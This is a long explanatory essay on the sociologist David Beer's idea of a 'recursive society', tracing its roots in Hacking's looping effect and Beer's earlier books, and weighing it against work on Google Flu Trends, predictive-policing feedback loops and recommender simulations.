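# David Beer on the recursive society: how algorithms and data loop back into social life

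## How Beer came to the idea, 2009 to 2021

The recursive society is the sociologist David Beer's name for a society in which algorithms routinely work on data that earlier algorithms have shaped, and have done so for so long that the looping is part of the infrastructure. An algorithm here is a piece of code that sorts, ranks or decides, for instance which song to play next or whose post to put at the top of a page. *The problem of researching a recursive society* (Beer, 2022) presents the idea as a difficulty for anyone who studies social life, because many earlier rounds of data processing have already influenced what people do today, and researchers can't easily separate out that influence. Beer had been working towards this five-page article for more than a decade.

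Beer became a lecturer at the University of York in 2008, two years after finishing a doctorate on digital music cultures, and is now Professor of Sociology there, according to his staff page, *Professor David Beer*. He writes about culture, data and algorithms. He is not Stafford Beer, the cybernetician who also worked on feedback, took part in Chile's Cybersyn project and is the subject of Crooked Timber's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* (2023).

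### Feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes part of its own later input. In a heating system, the loop dampens change, because the thermostat turns the heating off once the radiator has warmed the room. Other loops reinforce change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

A music service can reinforce a listener's leanings or dampen them. Suppose a listener who likes jazz and folk equally happens to play six jazz tracks and four folk tracks in the first week. The service infers a leaning towards jazz and suggests seven jazz tracks and three folk tracks for the second week. If the listener mostly plays what is suggested, the second week's log will show about seven to three. That looks like stronger evidence of a taste for jazz, but part of it comes from the service's own suggestions, and nothing in the log separates that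 part from the rest. A service that deliberately suggested more of whatever the listener had played least would dampen the drift. In media studies, Mathieu and Pruulmann Vengerfeldt describe the general circuit in *The data loop of media and audience*. Media companies collect and analyse people's traces, feed them back as new experiences, and so obtain more data.

When Spotify turned ten, Beer (2016) asked in *Could algorithms be shaping our music tastes?* whether recommendation systems might be forming the tastes they are meant to predict, something like a self-fulfilling prophecy. Older explanations attributed taste to personality, family and friends, or social class, and Beer wanted to add the systems through which people now find music. Beer answered the objection that the predictions are often poor by arguing that even an odd suggestion helps determine what a listener hears, and that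 people form attachments to music they have come across. The mechanism is plausible, but this was a short blog post with no listening data, and Beer wavered over how much to claim, first describing the effect as something "we have to wonder" about and then, in the next paragraph, calling some influence on taste inevitable.

### People who change when someone classifies them

The idea that measuring people changes them is much older than streaming. The philosopher Ian Hacking called it the "looping effect" in *Making up people* (London Review of Books, 2006). When researchers classify a group of people, the classification changes how those people behave and understand themselves. It then no longer quite fits them, and researchers have to revise it.

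Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade the mean number was 17. The higher number fed back into the standard set of symptoms, therapists routinely elicited more personalities, and patients who learnt that the accepted cause was early sexual abuse retrieved memories of it. Clinics, conferences and television talk shows spread the diagnosis and knowledge about it.

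Hacking distinguishes two claims about multiple personality. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, which believers and sceptics can dispute indefinitely. The second is that this was not a way to be a person in 1955 but had become one by 1985. The looping effect needs only the second claim, so Hacking does not have to say that the patients were faking. High-functioning autism is a clearer example. Hacking thinks it absurd to say that no such people existed in 1950, but they did not yet live, or deal with family and employers, as people of that kind. The effect may be weaker where a condition rests on a stable biological regularity, as schizophrenia perhaps does.

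In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) dated his studies of this two-way influence back to 1983, well before recommendation feeds existed. His list of the "engines" that make up people starts with counting, quantifying and creating norms, and ends with resistance, when people take a classification back from the experts, as gay activists did.

Beer's idea clearly draws on Hacking, whom he cites in 2022 for its long history, but their cases differ in ways that affect how much of Hacking's account carries over. Multiple personality, Hacking's example, changed over years as doctors and patients who knew the name of the diagnosis talked to one another. A music service can update its suggestions after every song, and listeners may never learn how it has classified them, which makes it hard for them to respond to the classification.

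In *Loops, ladders and links* (2020), Marion Fourcade, a sociologist at Berkeley, and Fleur Johns, a legal scholar at UNSW Sydney, consider the human and mechanical loops together. They compare social learning, through which people pick up habits and roles from those around them, with machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data without explicit rules for doing so. Both need a constant supply of material, which Fourcade and Johns call data hunger, and both build up meaning gradually, layer by layer.

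On social media, each of the two processes feeds the other. People who stop posting become less visible, so users learn to post often, and the ranking program uses their posts and reactions as data to select what to show. Uber warned riders on its Egyptian site that their own rating might fall if they never rated their drivers. Tinder sold "boosts" at $1.99 that moved a profile towards the front of the queue for half an hour. Such interactions produce the "ladders" of the title, which rank people, and the "links", which group them with others of apparently similar type. Hacking had described people changing in response to a label, whereas Fourcade and Johns describe people working to make themselves legible to a program, which in turn adjusts to the results.

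Fourcade and Johns also give a reason why such loops might become harder to change over time. The more data a system has absorbed, the less any new item can shift it, so a person whose identity a fraudster has misused online may find that accurate information added later has little effect. This is close to what Beer would later say about layers. They acknowledge some limits to the argument. Stock-control systems malfunctioned early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when shoppers stopped behaving as the models predicted from their training data, and the Chinese platform WeChat has features that connect strangers and so can loosen social habits. Fourcade and Johns draw mostly on other people's studies of social media, and they do not estimate how much of anyone's behaviour a loop accounts for. Beer's 2022 reference list does not include them, which suggests parallel work more than influence.

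### From circulation to loops upon loops

In December 2019 Harrison Smith, a lecturer at Sheffield, asked Beer whether his books had some larger continuity, in an interview published as Smith and Beer's *Data Quirks and Impressions*. Beer answered that three of them formed a "loose trilogy" about the circulation of data, and that he had not known this when he began. The connection from his early work to 2022 is therefore partly drawn in hindsight, though Beer's references and remarks support much of it.

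Beer took the earliest step before the trilogy, in a 2009 article in *New Media & Society* about Web 2.0, the name at the time for sites whose users supplied much of the content. He drew on writers who had described software "sinking" into everyday life and "sorting" it. He also examined in detail the work of the sociologist Scott Lash, who used the phrase "power through the algorithm" for power that operates from within the systems people use and depends less on winning their assent from above. Beer's later argument starts from this setting, in which code sorts everyday life mostly unnoticed. In 2022 he used the word "sinking" again to show how far his thinking had moved, writing that the recursive society is "not just about the sinking of algorithms into the everyday".

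In *The new circulations of culture*, a summary of his book *Popular Culture and New Media* (2013) for a general audience, Beer was already describing "recursive circulations" of by-product data, the traces people leave when they play a song or tag a photograph. Culture had always circulated through shared symbols, images and trends, but now the circulation took the material form of data, which folded back into daily life. Beer saw this happening through recommendation algorithms that filter what people come across, through people who play with data themselves (making visualisations, watching what is trending), and through devices that work data into bodily routines. He acknowledged that researchers had little understanding of how recommendations shape taste. That question was still open nine years later, when he built on his account of how data folds back into daily life.

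With *Metric Power* (2016), Beer moved from culture to power and added a history. The book covers measurement, the circulation of the resulting numbers, and the possibilities those numbers open or close for people. Beer argues in the opening chapter that neoliberal competition, roughly the running of social life like a market, takes hold and spreads through metrics. He told Smith that he had gone through the history of social statistics to think about how classification systems "make us up", which is Hacking's theme in nearly Hacking's words. In 2022, Beer cited fifty pages of the book as the genealogy of recursivity, to support his concession that social life has always fed back on itself.

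The book also drew a complaint that has followed Beer's work since. Williams (2017), a clinician and geneticist writing in *Book Review*, was irritated by the scarcity of case studies and figures, then began to suspect that it was partly deliberate, since Beer was writing about a culture that distrusts whatever it cannot count. Williams also objected that Beer touched on agency without pursuing who drives the spread of metrics, who gains from it and why people go along with it, and asked, "How can resistance start if we don't know what we are resisting?" The missing account of agency is harder to excuse than the lack of figures, which has at least a possible defence. The same objection applies to the 2022 article, which has no case study either.

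In the cultural examples, the loop runs mainly through users, because data change what people encounter and therefore what they do. In *The social power of algorithms*, Beer (2017) pointed out that the algorithm changes too. Designers build it with a particular view of the social world and certain outcomes in mind, and they recode it when the outcomes disappoint, so the results of one version influence the next. Beer concluded that detaching an algorithm from its social setting to study its effects is likely to be a mistake. The 2022 argument applies the same criticism to researchers who detach people from algorithms.

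The 2017 article opens with the television series *Casual*, in which the owner of a dating site improves its matching algorithm so much that customers find lasting partners and leave. Prospective buyers of the company then want the predictions made worse. The story is a loop in which the results of the matching become a reason to redesign it, but Beer used it mainly to show that the *idea* of the algorithm has social force of its own, because people take the word to mean that decisions will be neutral, efficient and objective. He was also uneasy about his own title because it implied that algorithms hold power, when power might instead operate through them or appear only in their outcomes.

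*The Data Gaze*, the last book of the trilogy, came out at the end of 2018, according to its series editor's announcement in Progressive Geographies' *David Beer, The Data Gaze* (2018), though Beer's York page dates it 2019. The book is about the industry that sells data analysis. *The inescapable gaze of data analytics* (Beer, 2018) describes a technical and an organisational way that analysis spreads. Software such as Hadoop divides the processing of very large datasets among many machines, and vendors sell packages that turn ordinary staff into analysts, so the work no longer sits in a specialist office. Sellers' promises also help it spread. *Data imaginary* lists six of them: analytics will be fast, open to anyone, revealing, all-seeing, able to predict, and smart. In the 2019 interview, Beer compared such promises to a horizon that organisations never reach but that changes what they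 do as they chase it.

*The Data Gaze* matters to the later argument because it adds more loops. For a society to be recursive, employers, shops and insurers must collect data and act on it, not just one influential music service, and one system's effects must appear in another's records. Beer cites the book in 2022 for the claim that a recursive society rests on overlapping kinds of analysis. By 2019 he already doubted that people could easily reverse the process. He told Smith that social life ran on data and that the conveniences were attractive, even to him, such as a better automated Spotify playlist.

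Around then Beer felt that he had nothing more to say about data, and he turned to a book on the sociologist Georg Simmel, but he soon returned to data. In 2021 he and Benjamin Jacobsen published *Social Media and the Automatic Production of Memory*, on platforms that pick out users' old posts and present them as memories. The subject fits the looping idea well, with a loop that can take years. A photograph comes back long after its owner posted it, the owner reacts, and the reaction can guide what the platform brings back next. However, Beer does not cite the book in the 2022 article, so only its subject suggests that it belongs in this sequence.

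Beer first used the phrase "recursive society" in a short note for his Substack newsletter. In a later post, *Loop the loop*, he recalls that the note attracted a little interest and that he expanded it into an article, which *Big Data & Society* accepted after a round of reviews and revisions. He traces the idea to his 2013 work on circulation, but he thinks looping has escalated since then, and that loops now build on previous loops to form what he calls coils.

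Beer introduced the article in a post, using a story from the *Beastie Boys Book*. One of the band arrives at his bandmate MCA's house and finds a tape running out of the stereo, around some furniture and back into the stereo, with a few chair legs included to make the loop the right length for the sound MCA wanted. The story illustrates well how a loop can take over an ordinary room, but a closed tape plays the same sound each time round, whereas in recursivity each pass alters what the next one has to work with. At the end of the post Beer compares the loops of social life to the layers of a track, which is a closer match. If a producer loops a sound, plays over it, records the result and loops that, the first tape soon becomes impossible to pick out.

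## The 2022 argument and the first objections to it

*The problem of researching a recursive society* is a commentary with no data or method, and Beer doesn't recommend a method to others. He wanted to describe a difficulty and persuade other researchers to take it seriously, so the article depends on its reasoning and on how well that reasoning fits actual cases. Most of the cases below come from other people's work.

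### From one loop to a coil

Beer begins with a single feedback loop. An action leaves data, an algorithm uses the data to shape what that person or somebody else does next, and the new action leaves more data. He describes this as adding extra steps to social life, because a system now processes the record of earlier actions before the next one happens.

Beer then considers how many loops act together. Suppose the music service that nudged a listener towards jazz shares its logs with a ticket seller, which advertises a jazz concert. The listener goes and posts photographs, and a social network responds by putting jazz clips in the listener's feed. After a week of clips, the listener searches for more jazz on the music service, where the searches look like the listener's own idea. Each company has run one loop and mistaken the effects of the other two for the listener's taste. Beer calls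 this build-up a data coil, in which many loops run in different areas and each works on the results of earlier rounds.

Beer argues that once data collection is this thoroughly integrated, there is "no point of origin", and what people think of as their own data are an amalgam of earlier processing. This could mean that nobody can say when the looping started, or that earlier processing has touched all data. His argument about research needs the second meaning. He first says that loops have already affected everything, then, in the next sentence, that today's analysis works on data that are "at least partly" a product of previous analysis. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but the stronger one is a factual claim about every dataset, and he offers no evidence for it. A patient's blood group in a hospital database is an obvious exception, although an algorithm may have influenced which patients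 reached the hospital.

Beer's main illustration is a diagram from *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (Zuboff, 2018), a chapter of Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff calls it the behavioral value reinvestment cycle. People search on Google and leave by-products such as their spelling, click patterns and time spent on a page. Google analyses these to improve the service, for instance by adding a spell check. The better service attracts more searches, which produce more data. Beer finds the diagram useful for describing one loop but too simple to describe a society. In practice the stages would follow one another so fast that they blurred, and several versions of the cycle would be acting on the same user. Above all, the diagram is a snapshot, and Beer wants to know what happens after the cycle has repeated many times.

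He also connects the diagram with attempts to modify behaviour, which is not quite what Zuboff drew. The cycle depicts Google's first years, when, on Zuboff's account, the company used behavioural data entirely for its users' benefit, and it and its users needed each other about equally. Surveillance capitalism, her term for an economy built on predicting and influencing behaviour, came later and has a separate diagram. It shows Google collecting more data than it needs for improvements and selling business customers predictions made from the surplus, with the older cycle now subordinate to that trade. Zuboff had therefore already extended the single loop by adding a market, whereas Beer adds layers over time. The misreading doesn't undermine his argument, since a loop that serves its users can alter the record of their behaviour as much as one that exploits them. But looping and exploitation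 are therefore different complaints that need separate evidence.

### What Beer takes from Yuk Hui

Beer draws the concept of recursion from *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) by the philosopher Yuk Hui, a book about cybernetics (the study of control through feedback) and its roots in German philosophy. In an interview, *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (Lovink, 2019), Hui compared recursivity to a spiral in which every loop is different. The closed tape in the Beastie Boys story, by contrast, only repeats. The loops differ because of contingency, the circumstances the process meets on its way round. An unexpected event may cause a machine that works by linear causation, one thing pushing the next, to fail entirely, whereas a recursive process can absorb the event and develop. Hui's examples of recursive processes are living organisms and today's machine learning.

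Beer therefore holds that data coils need not be predictable, even though they draw on their own past, and he remarks that they may not take the form of springs. Two listeners with identical logs may get identical suggestions in March, but if one of them has a baby in April and starts playing lullabies, the suggestions will soon diverge.

Beer also adopts Hui's account of causes, in which "the cause is the totality of the loop". The first event in a loop does not explain the outcome the way the first push explains why the last domino in a row falls. The listener's drift began with six jazz tracks in the first week, but it would not have continued without the service's rule for choosing suggestions and the listener's habit of accepting them.

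Beer adapts Hui's ideas by giving recursivity priority over contingency, and writes that recursivity on its own would lock things into place. But Hui told Lovink that contingency is central to recursivity, and Erkan (2020), in *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, a review of Hui's book, also takes recursion to depend on contingency. If they are right, recursivity never operates on its own, and a loop without contingency is just repetition. Beer's ranking lets him write at length about how layers accumulate and rather little about what diverts them.

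### What looping does to research

Beer states the difficulties for researchers in general terms. They are easier to judge with cases attached.

Beer borrows Hui's word "singularity" for a single event or thing taken on its own, a sense unrelated to runaway machine intelligence. He objects that researchers who isolate one strip away the loops that gave it its form. Short videos are an example. In an essay for *Loop* (Molinari and Pavoni, 2024), a themed journal issue, Giulia Giorgi and Alessandro Gerosa of the University of Milan describe how a TikTok user can insert a snippet of someone else's video into a new one, place the two side by side, or reuse the sound. Creators copy templates that have recently done well, the recommendation system selects who sees the copies, and the material moves on to Instagram, where another system ranks it. Explaining why one clip drew a million views therefore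 means considering the clips it copied, the clips that copied it and both platforms' ranking systems. Giorgi and Gerosa call this a "loop of loops", though they support it with a few chosen examples and don't trace any clip through the whole circuit. A researcher interested in a clip's content, and not in why it spread, can fairly safely study it alone.

Beginnings are easier to find than Beer suggests, at least for single loops. He says Zuboff's diagram has no beginning or end, but her history of Google includes a beginning. The company was incorporated in 1998, and at first it stored the by-products of searches haphazardly and ignored them. Amit Patel, a young Stanford graduate student, worked on the logs and became convinced that they could reveal what users thought and felt. Google's engineers soon began to feed the data back into the search engine. According to an observer Zuboff quotes,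 rival search engines of the 1990s could have done the same but did not pursue it. Beer could reply that he allows that someone might locate a beginning and warns only against mistaking it for the cause.

Endings are harder to identify. Giorgi and Gerosa note that Netflix tried a feed of short clips called Fast Laughs and has since discontinued it. That loop is over, but the same format continues on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so a study of Netflix alone would record an ending that a study of short video would not. Beer claims only that the moment under study is unlikely to be the end of a coil, even if the coil does eventually end.

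Google Flu Trends, which estimated levels of flu from Google searches, is a clear example of the trouble with causes. It was meant to predict the figures of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Lazer and colleagues (2014) examined why it went wrong in *The Parable of Google Flu*. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the system's estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. The system's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Most commentators attributed the errors to a media panic that made healthy people search for flu. But earlier panics had not disrupted its estimates, and one bad season could not explain two years of overestimates.

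Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, so a person who looked up flu might next look up flu treatments. By February 2012 it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Searches for treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. It seems Google was prompting searches and then counting them as signs of illness. Still, the evidence is a correlation, and Google's search blog listed 86 changes to the search engine in June and July 2012 alone, any of which might have contributed. This is the problem Beer describes, since illness, news coverage, the engineers' changes and other people's past searches all went into the same number.

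But at least one of the system's failures did not come from a loop. Its first version matched 50 million search terms against only 1,152 data points, and so picked up terms that were popular in winter but unrelated to flu, such as those about high school basketball. Lazer and colleagues call it part flu detector, part winter detector. This was an ordinary statistical mistake, which a researcher looking only for recursion would have missed.

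Contingency is the hardest thing to judge, because each course of events happens only once. In February 2024 a TikTok user called ReesaTeesa told the story of her six-month marriage to a man who turned out to be a pathological liar. She told it in about fifty videos of around ten minutes each, on a platform built around short clips, and each episode drew millions of views. Giorgi and Gerosa count the series among the uses that run against the platform's logic, though they admit that nobody can know whether she intended that. The story, the recommendation system and luck may all have played a part, and we can't compare what happened with a case in which the first episode flopped. A surprise also doesn't necessarily break the loop. If other creators copy the long format and the system learns to promote it, the accident becomes input to the next round of the loop, much as Hui describes.

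Many contingencies are more ordinary than this and push the other way. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* gives the example of a reader who gets so many sports stories that they lose interest and click on something else. The recommendation system detects the drop in clicks and offers less sport. The paper's general claim that such loops settle at some equilibrium still has to be tested by others. If it holds even some of the time, a coil will contain dampening loops as well as reinforcing ones, and adding loops need not increase distortion. Beer quotes a description of feedback loops as "escalating" and doesn't consider that other loops might cancel out.

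### What is new, and whether there is an outside

Beer concedes that social life has always fed back on itself, but he thinks data analysis has made this feedback faster and more intense and created new forms of it. His more distinctive claim is that recursion is now coded into the infrastructure in which people live. A bank run is an old kind of loop, in which depositors hear a rumour that the bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. It works only if people hear the rumour and act on it. A credit score can create a loop even if the borrower has never heard of the scoring system. A low score makes a loan more expensive, which can lead to a missed payment and an even lower score.

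That is a real difference, but Beer asserts it more than he argues for it. He doesn't say how much looping a society needs before it counts as recursive, or which societies don't qualify. He also calls recursivity "perhaps the biggest issue" facing anyone who tries to understand the social world, without comparing it to any other. Secrecy is one possible rival, judging by Google Flu Trends. Google never documented the 45 search terms the system used, and Lazer and colleagues concluded that even someone with all of Google's data could not have repeated the original analysis from what the company had published. Secrecy is a separate problem from looping, because Google could have fixed it by publishing more, which would not have fixed the looping.

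The article ends by claiming that data loops are already piled so deep that there is "no space outside from which to pull at the threads". Beer means that researchers are inside the thing they study. For example, a sociologist looking for studies of recommendation algorithms will probably use a search engine and read the top-ranked results first.

If "outside" means a position free of every loop, Beer is probably right, but most researchers need only a position outside the loop they are studying. The flu researchers had one, because the CDC based its figures on reports from laboratories across the United States. Those figures were not perfectly independent of Google, since an alarming search result may send someone to a doctor, but Google's suggested searches did not generate them the way they generated search counts. Comparing Google's estimates with the CDC's figures was enough to expose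 the error.

The CDC data also helped to correct Google's forecasts. When Lazer and colleagues compared forecasts, the average error was 0.486 for Google's system alone, 0.311 for a projection from older CDC figures, and 0.232 for the two combined. The search data still contained useful information when combined with CDC figures, even though Google's own loop had distorted them. For much of social life there is no equivalent of the CDC, and the article does not address whether anyone can estimate causes in practice without one.

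### Carrigan's reply

The sociologist Mark Carrigan responded within months in a September 2022 blog post, *Reflexivity, contingency and platforms*. He welcomed looping as a useful way to describe social life. He agreed that layered loops make knowledge harder to obtain, especially because platform companies are secretive, and that they make deliberate political change harder still. His objections concern what people can do about loops and whether looping amounts to a new kind of society.

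Carrigan starts from Beer's distinction between single loops and coils. A person who understands a system, and is inclined to think about it, can recognise that what they do today will affect what it offers them tomorrow. Sociologists call this capacity reflexivity. Groups can also work to spread it by teaching people how platforms shape their choices. Carrigan worries that Beer's idea of coils reduces all this to a system of power so diffuse that nobody could grasp it.

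Beer's text contains part of an answer. Following Hui, he says that looping is open to the actions and practices of the people inside it, and he leaves open whether coils can be altered much once they are in place. He could add that someone who understands one loop may not understand another. The jazz listener who understands the music service may still know nothing of what the ticket seller has inferred. But Beer never discusses what people who understand a loop might do, and Carrigan is surely right that their understanding is itself one of the contingencies that can change a loop's direction. Bazan Royuela (2025), in *Algorithmic Interaction Ritual Chains on TikTok*, has since argued from fieldwork that users actively help make the loops.

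Carrigan also points out that entanglement comes in degrees. Different people are caught up in different coils at different times, and sociologists can ask under what conditions someone is more likely to react one way than another. Some of Beer's wording implies degrees, such as the "level and density" of recursivity and coils that extend further back as time passes, but his conclusions leave no room for them. If everything is already affected and there is no outside, a courier who takes every job from an app is in the same position as a pensioner who pays in cash. This is Carrigan's most damaging objection, because a researcher can't test a claim about loops without comparing people who are more exposed to them with people who are less exposed.

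Carrigan's charge that Beer presents a false choice is less fair. Carrigan says Beer sets endless coils against an old-fashioned fixation on isolated events, when one can stop searching for first beginnings without treating everything as flow. But Beer explicitly asks for research that considers moments of judgement, decision and practice together with the recursion going on behind and beyond them, which is the middle position Carrigan wants, or close to it. Beer invites the criticism by stating this position only once, in passing, and then ending with the image of a pile of loops with no way in.

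Finally, Carrigan doubts that recursion through data coils differs fundamentally from the historical character of all social action. People have always acted in situations shaped by earlier actions, and in his view an immense change in speed and spread does not by itself make a new kind of social life. He reads the phrase "recursive society" as announcing a new epoch, but Beer had already denied that he was describing a complete rupture, so the two are closer on this point than the exchange suggests. They still differ over infrastructure, where Beer weakens his own case by noting a parallel with Colin Koopman's work on historical data systems, which people also "fastened" into place over time. Beer doesn't explain what algorithmic systems add besides speed and number, as he needs to if older systems were also built into social life.

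Carrigan (2025) keeps to this caution in *After 16 years and 7 months I've finished Platform and Agency*. He warns against both declaring a "digital age" too early and denying that anything has changed, and he argues that platforms reconfigure human agency without replacing it. He doesn't mention Beer there. His warning applies more to the name "recursive society" than to the article, because Beer is usually more careful in the text than in the title.

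## Attempts to trace and measure loops, 2022 to 2026

An invented example shows what a researcher can and cannot learn about a loop from good records. Two districts, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime, but for historical reasons the police have recorded 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside. In each round they allocate 100 patrol hours between the districts, and officers find one offence per hour in either place.

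If the police divide the hours in proportion to the records, they find 60 more offences in Northside and 40 more in Southside, which brings the records to 120 and 80. Northside's share is still 60%, and an analyst could easily take this to confirm that the district has more crime. If the police instead send every patrol to whichever district has the longer record, Northside gains 100 offences and Southside none. Northside's share rises to 80% after one round (160 of 200) and to about 87% after two (260 of 300).

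A researcher with the patrol log can correct for this by dividing each round's finds by the patrol hours, which gives the true rate of one offence per hour in both districts. This only works if officers patrolled both. When they all went to Northside, no rate can be calculated for Southside.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a similar loop with chance added. Each day one officer visits one of two districts, with odds set by the records, and may or may not find an offence. If crime is equal, each district's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. Starting from 60 and 40, the first district's share would usually settle between 50% and 70%, and more patrolling would not bring it closer to an even split. But if a visit finds crime 10%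 of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the district with 11%. Each visit there is slightly more likely to add a record, and each record makes further visits more likely.

Their correction discards some of the offences officers find. If the police spend 90% of their days in one district, the program drops 90% of the offences they find there and 10% of those they find in the other, so that the two districts count equally. Ensign and colleagues tried this in a simulation of the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use implied that the busier area should get 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected model ended up sending 100% there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it. But the correction assumes that officers and residents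 detect crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it may fail where they don't.

Now suppose that an insurer uses the police records to set premiums in the invented districts, and so charges more in Northside. Some households that can afford to move do so, a few shops close, and burglars find more empty buildings. Two years later, an hour of patrol finds 1.2 offences in Northside and 0.9 in Southside. Dividing finds by hours still gives the correct rates, but the districts now really differ, partly because of the old records. The patrol log contains nothing about who moved or why. To estimate the insurer's effect, a researcher would need its past prices, data on household moves and a counterfactual baseline (an estimate of what would have happened without the algorithm), perhaps from similar districts where insurers ignored police records. This is the step from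 a loop to what Beer calls a coil, because the effects of one system have become facts about the world that another system records accurately.

### Where a decision feeds back

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions. They distinguished five feedback loops, all of which a lender can produce, by the part of the system that the decision changes.

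| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | People from a group that the lender often refuses stop applying |
| Individual | The person | A refusal leaves someone less able to repay a later loan |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | Repaying a loan raises the credit score |
| Model | The data the program learns from | The lender sees repayments only from people who got loans |
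| Outcome | The result the program tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

The patrol example is a model loop, since the police learn about crime only where they patrol. The insurer's effect is closer to an individual loop because the insurer changes the district itself, and dividing by patrol hours does not correct for that change. The same distinction applies to the listener whom a music service nudged towards jazz. If the suggestions stopped, the listener would keep playing jazz if the service had changed their taste, but would go back to folk if it had changed only the log. The log looks the same in both cases while the suggestions continue.

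Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users and one item to recommend. In the sampling simulation, 496 users belonged to a group with a high average interest in the item (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1) and 504 to a group with a low one (0.3). The platform recommended the item to anyone whose predicted interest passed 0.5, and everyone else left. New users replaced them, and the larger a group's current share, the more likely a newcomer was to belong to it. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed at that size. Anyone studying the platform at that point would find satisfied and fairly similar users, and would see no sign of those who had left.

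The feature loop, by contrast, reduced bias. At the start, the program underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on average. Each recommendation produced a new, accurate observation of what the user wanted, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. This result depends on the assumption that the new observations are accurate, and the sampling result on the assumption that people leave. Still, the feature loop is a counterexample to the idea that data get further from the truth each time they pass through an algorithm.

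### Loops that settle down

In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, the communication researcher Damian Trilling gives three reasons why most loops don't grow without limit. Some are dampening loops, like the bored sports reader's. Reinforcing loops level off, because nobody can spend more than 24 hours a day on a platform and opinions can only become so extreme. And outside influences, such as a newspaper's editorial policy, keep interfering. In one of the article's examples, a bot posted a message whenever a government agency edited Wikipedia. Journalists reported on the edits, the agencies edited less, and the bot had less to post, so the story lost its news value.

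This is a good argument against assuming that every loop ends in disaster, but a loop can settle on a result that is inaccurate or unfair. Northside's share held steady at 60%. The officer who visits only the district with 11% has also reached an equilibrium, as has the platform with 89 users left from one group. Researchers therefore have to examine where a loop settles as well as whether it does.

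Trilling also points out that directed acyclic graphs, the diagrams researchers use for causal claims, can't contain loops, and concludes that the usual framework of causal inference is unavailable. That goes too far. The article itself quotes the media scholar Michael Slater, who calls the loop a graphic convenience that ignores time. With dates added, the patrol loop becomes a chain in which January's records determine February's patrols, which produce new records that determine March's patrols, and no arrow returns to an earlier event. *Learning Why Things Change* (2012) describes a cycle in such a graph as "an acyclic structure extending across time". *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that causes can't work backwards, so the ban on cycles rules out only mutual influence within a single moment.

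Laying the loop out over time makes Beer's problem more manageable, because a researcher can ask how a change in February's patrols would affect March's records without finding where the looping began. But the observations have to be more frequent than the rounds of the loop. If a music service updates its suggestions after every song but releases only weekly totals, each total combines dozens of rounds, and the researcher again can't separate cause from effect. The chain also leaves out causes that nobody recorded, such as the insurer.

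### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Since companies rarely release such detailed records, many researchers simulate the loop instead. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that recommendations broadened what each simulated Amazon customer bought but concentrated the store's total sales on fewer products, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion four months later in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*.

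The 2026 study starts from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the real listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. On each simulated day, a user picks as many items as the real person did on the matching date. With a set probability, called the adoption rate, the user takes one of 20 recommendations. Otherwise the user chooses from a mixture of generally popular items (40%), personal favourites (40%) and unfamiliar ones (20%). The recommender retrains on the resulting choices every month for two years. Barlacchi and colleagues ran the simulation with eight recommendation algorithms and adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when choices are spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to one item.

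At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who followed more recommendations spread their listening more evenly, whichever algorithm they used. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was mild, but total sales became more concentrated. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for the whole store rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. In one comparison, coffee sales were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86.4% lower.

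But each individual's diversity fell over the months, on both sites and at all adoption rates. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain for individuals is an illusion and that the loop narrows what people consume. The decline is real within the simulation, but their explanation is doubtful, because diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommendations completely. The decline probably has another cause, likely the rules for unaided choice, which keep offering people their own favourites. Barlacchi and colleagues treat the comparison between adoption rates as misleading, but it isolates the effect of the recommender because nothing else changes. By that comparison, recommendations did make individual listening more even, although with SpectralCF this mostly meant redistributing plays among artists people already knew.

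A simulation can compare worlds with and without recommendations, which nobody can do with a whole society, but its results depend on the behaviour its designers allow. The simulated customers can't get bored and leave, because the program fixes how much they consume, so the simulation leaves out one of the most common dampening loops. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, warn more generally that the choice of settings can rule out unexpected results in advance. They write that to trace a loop on a real platform, researchers would need to know, for every round, what the system recommended, how users reacted and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Researchers usually get data only on users' choices.

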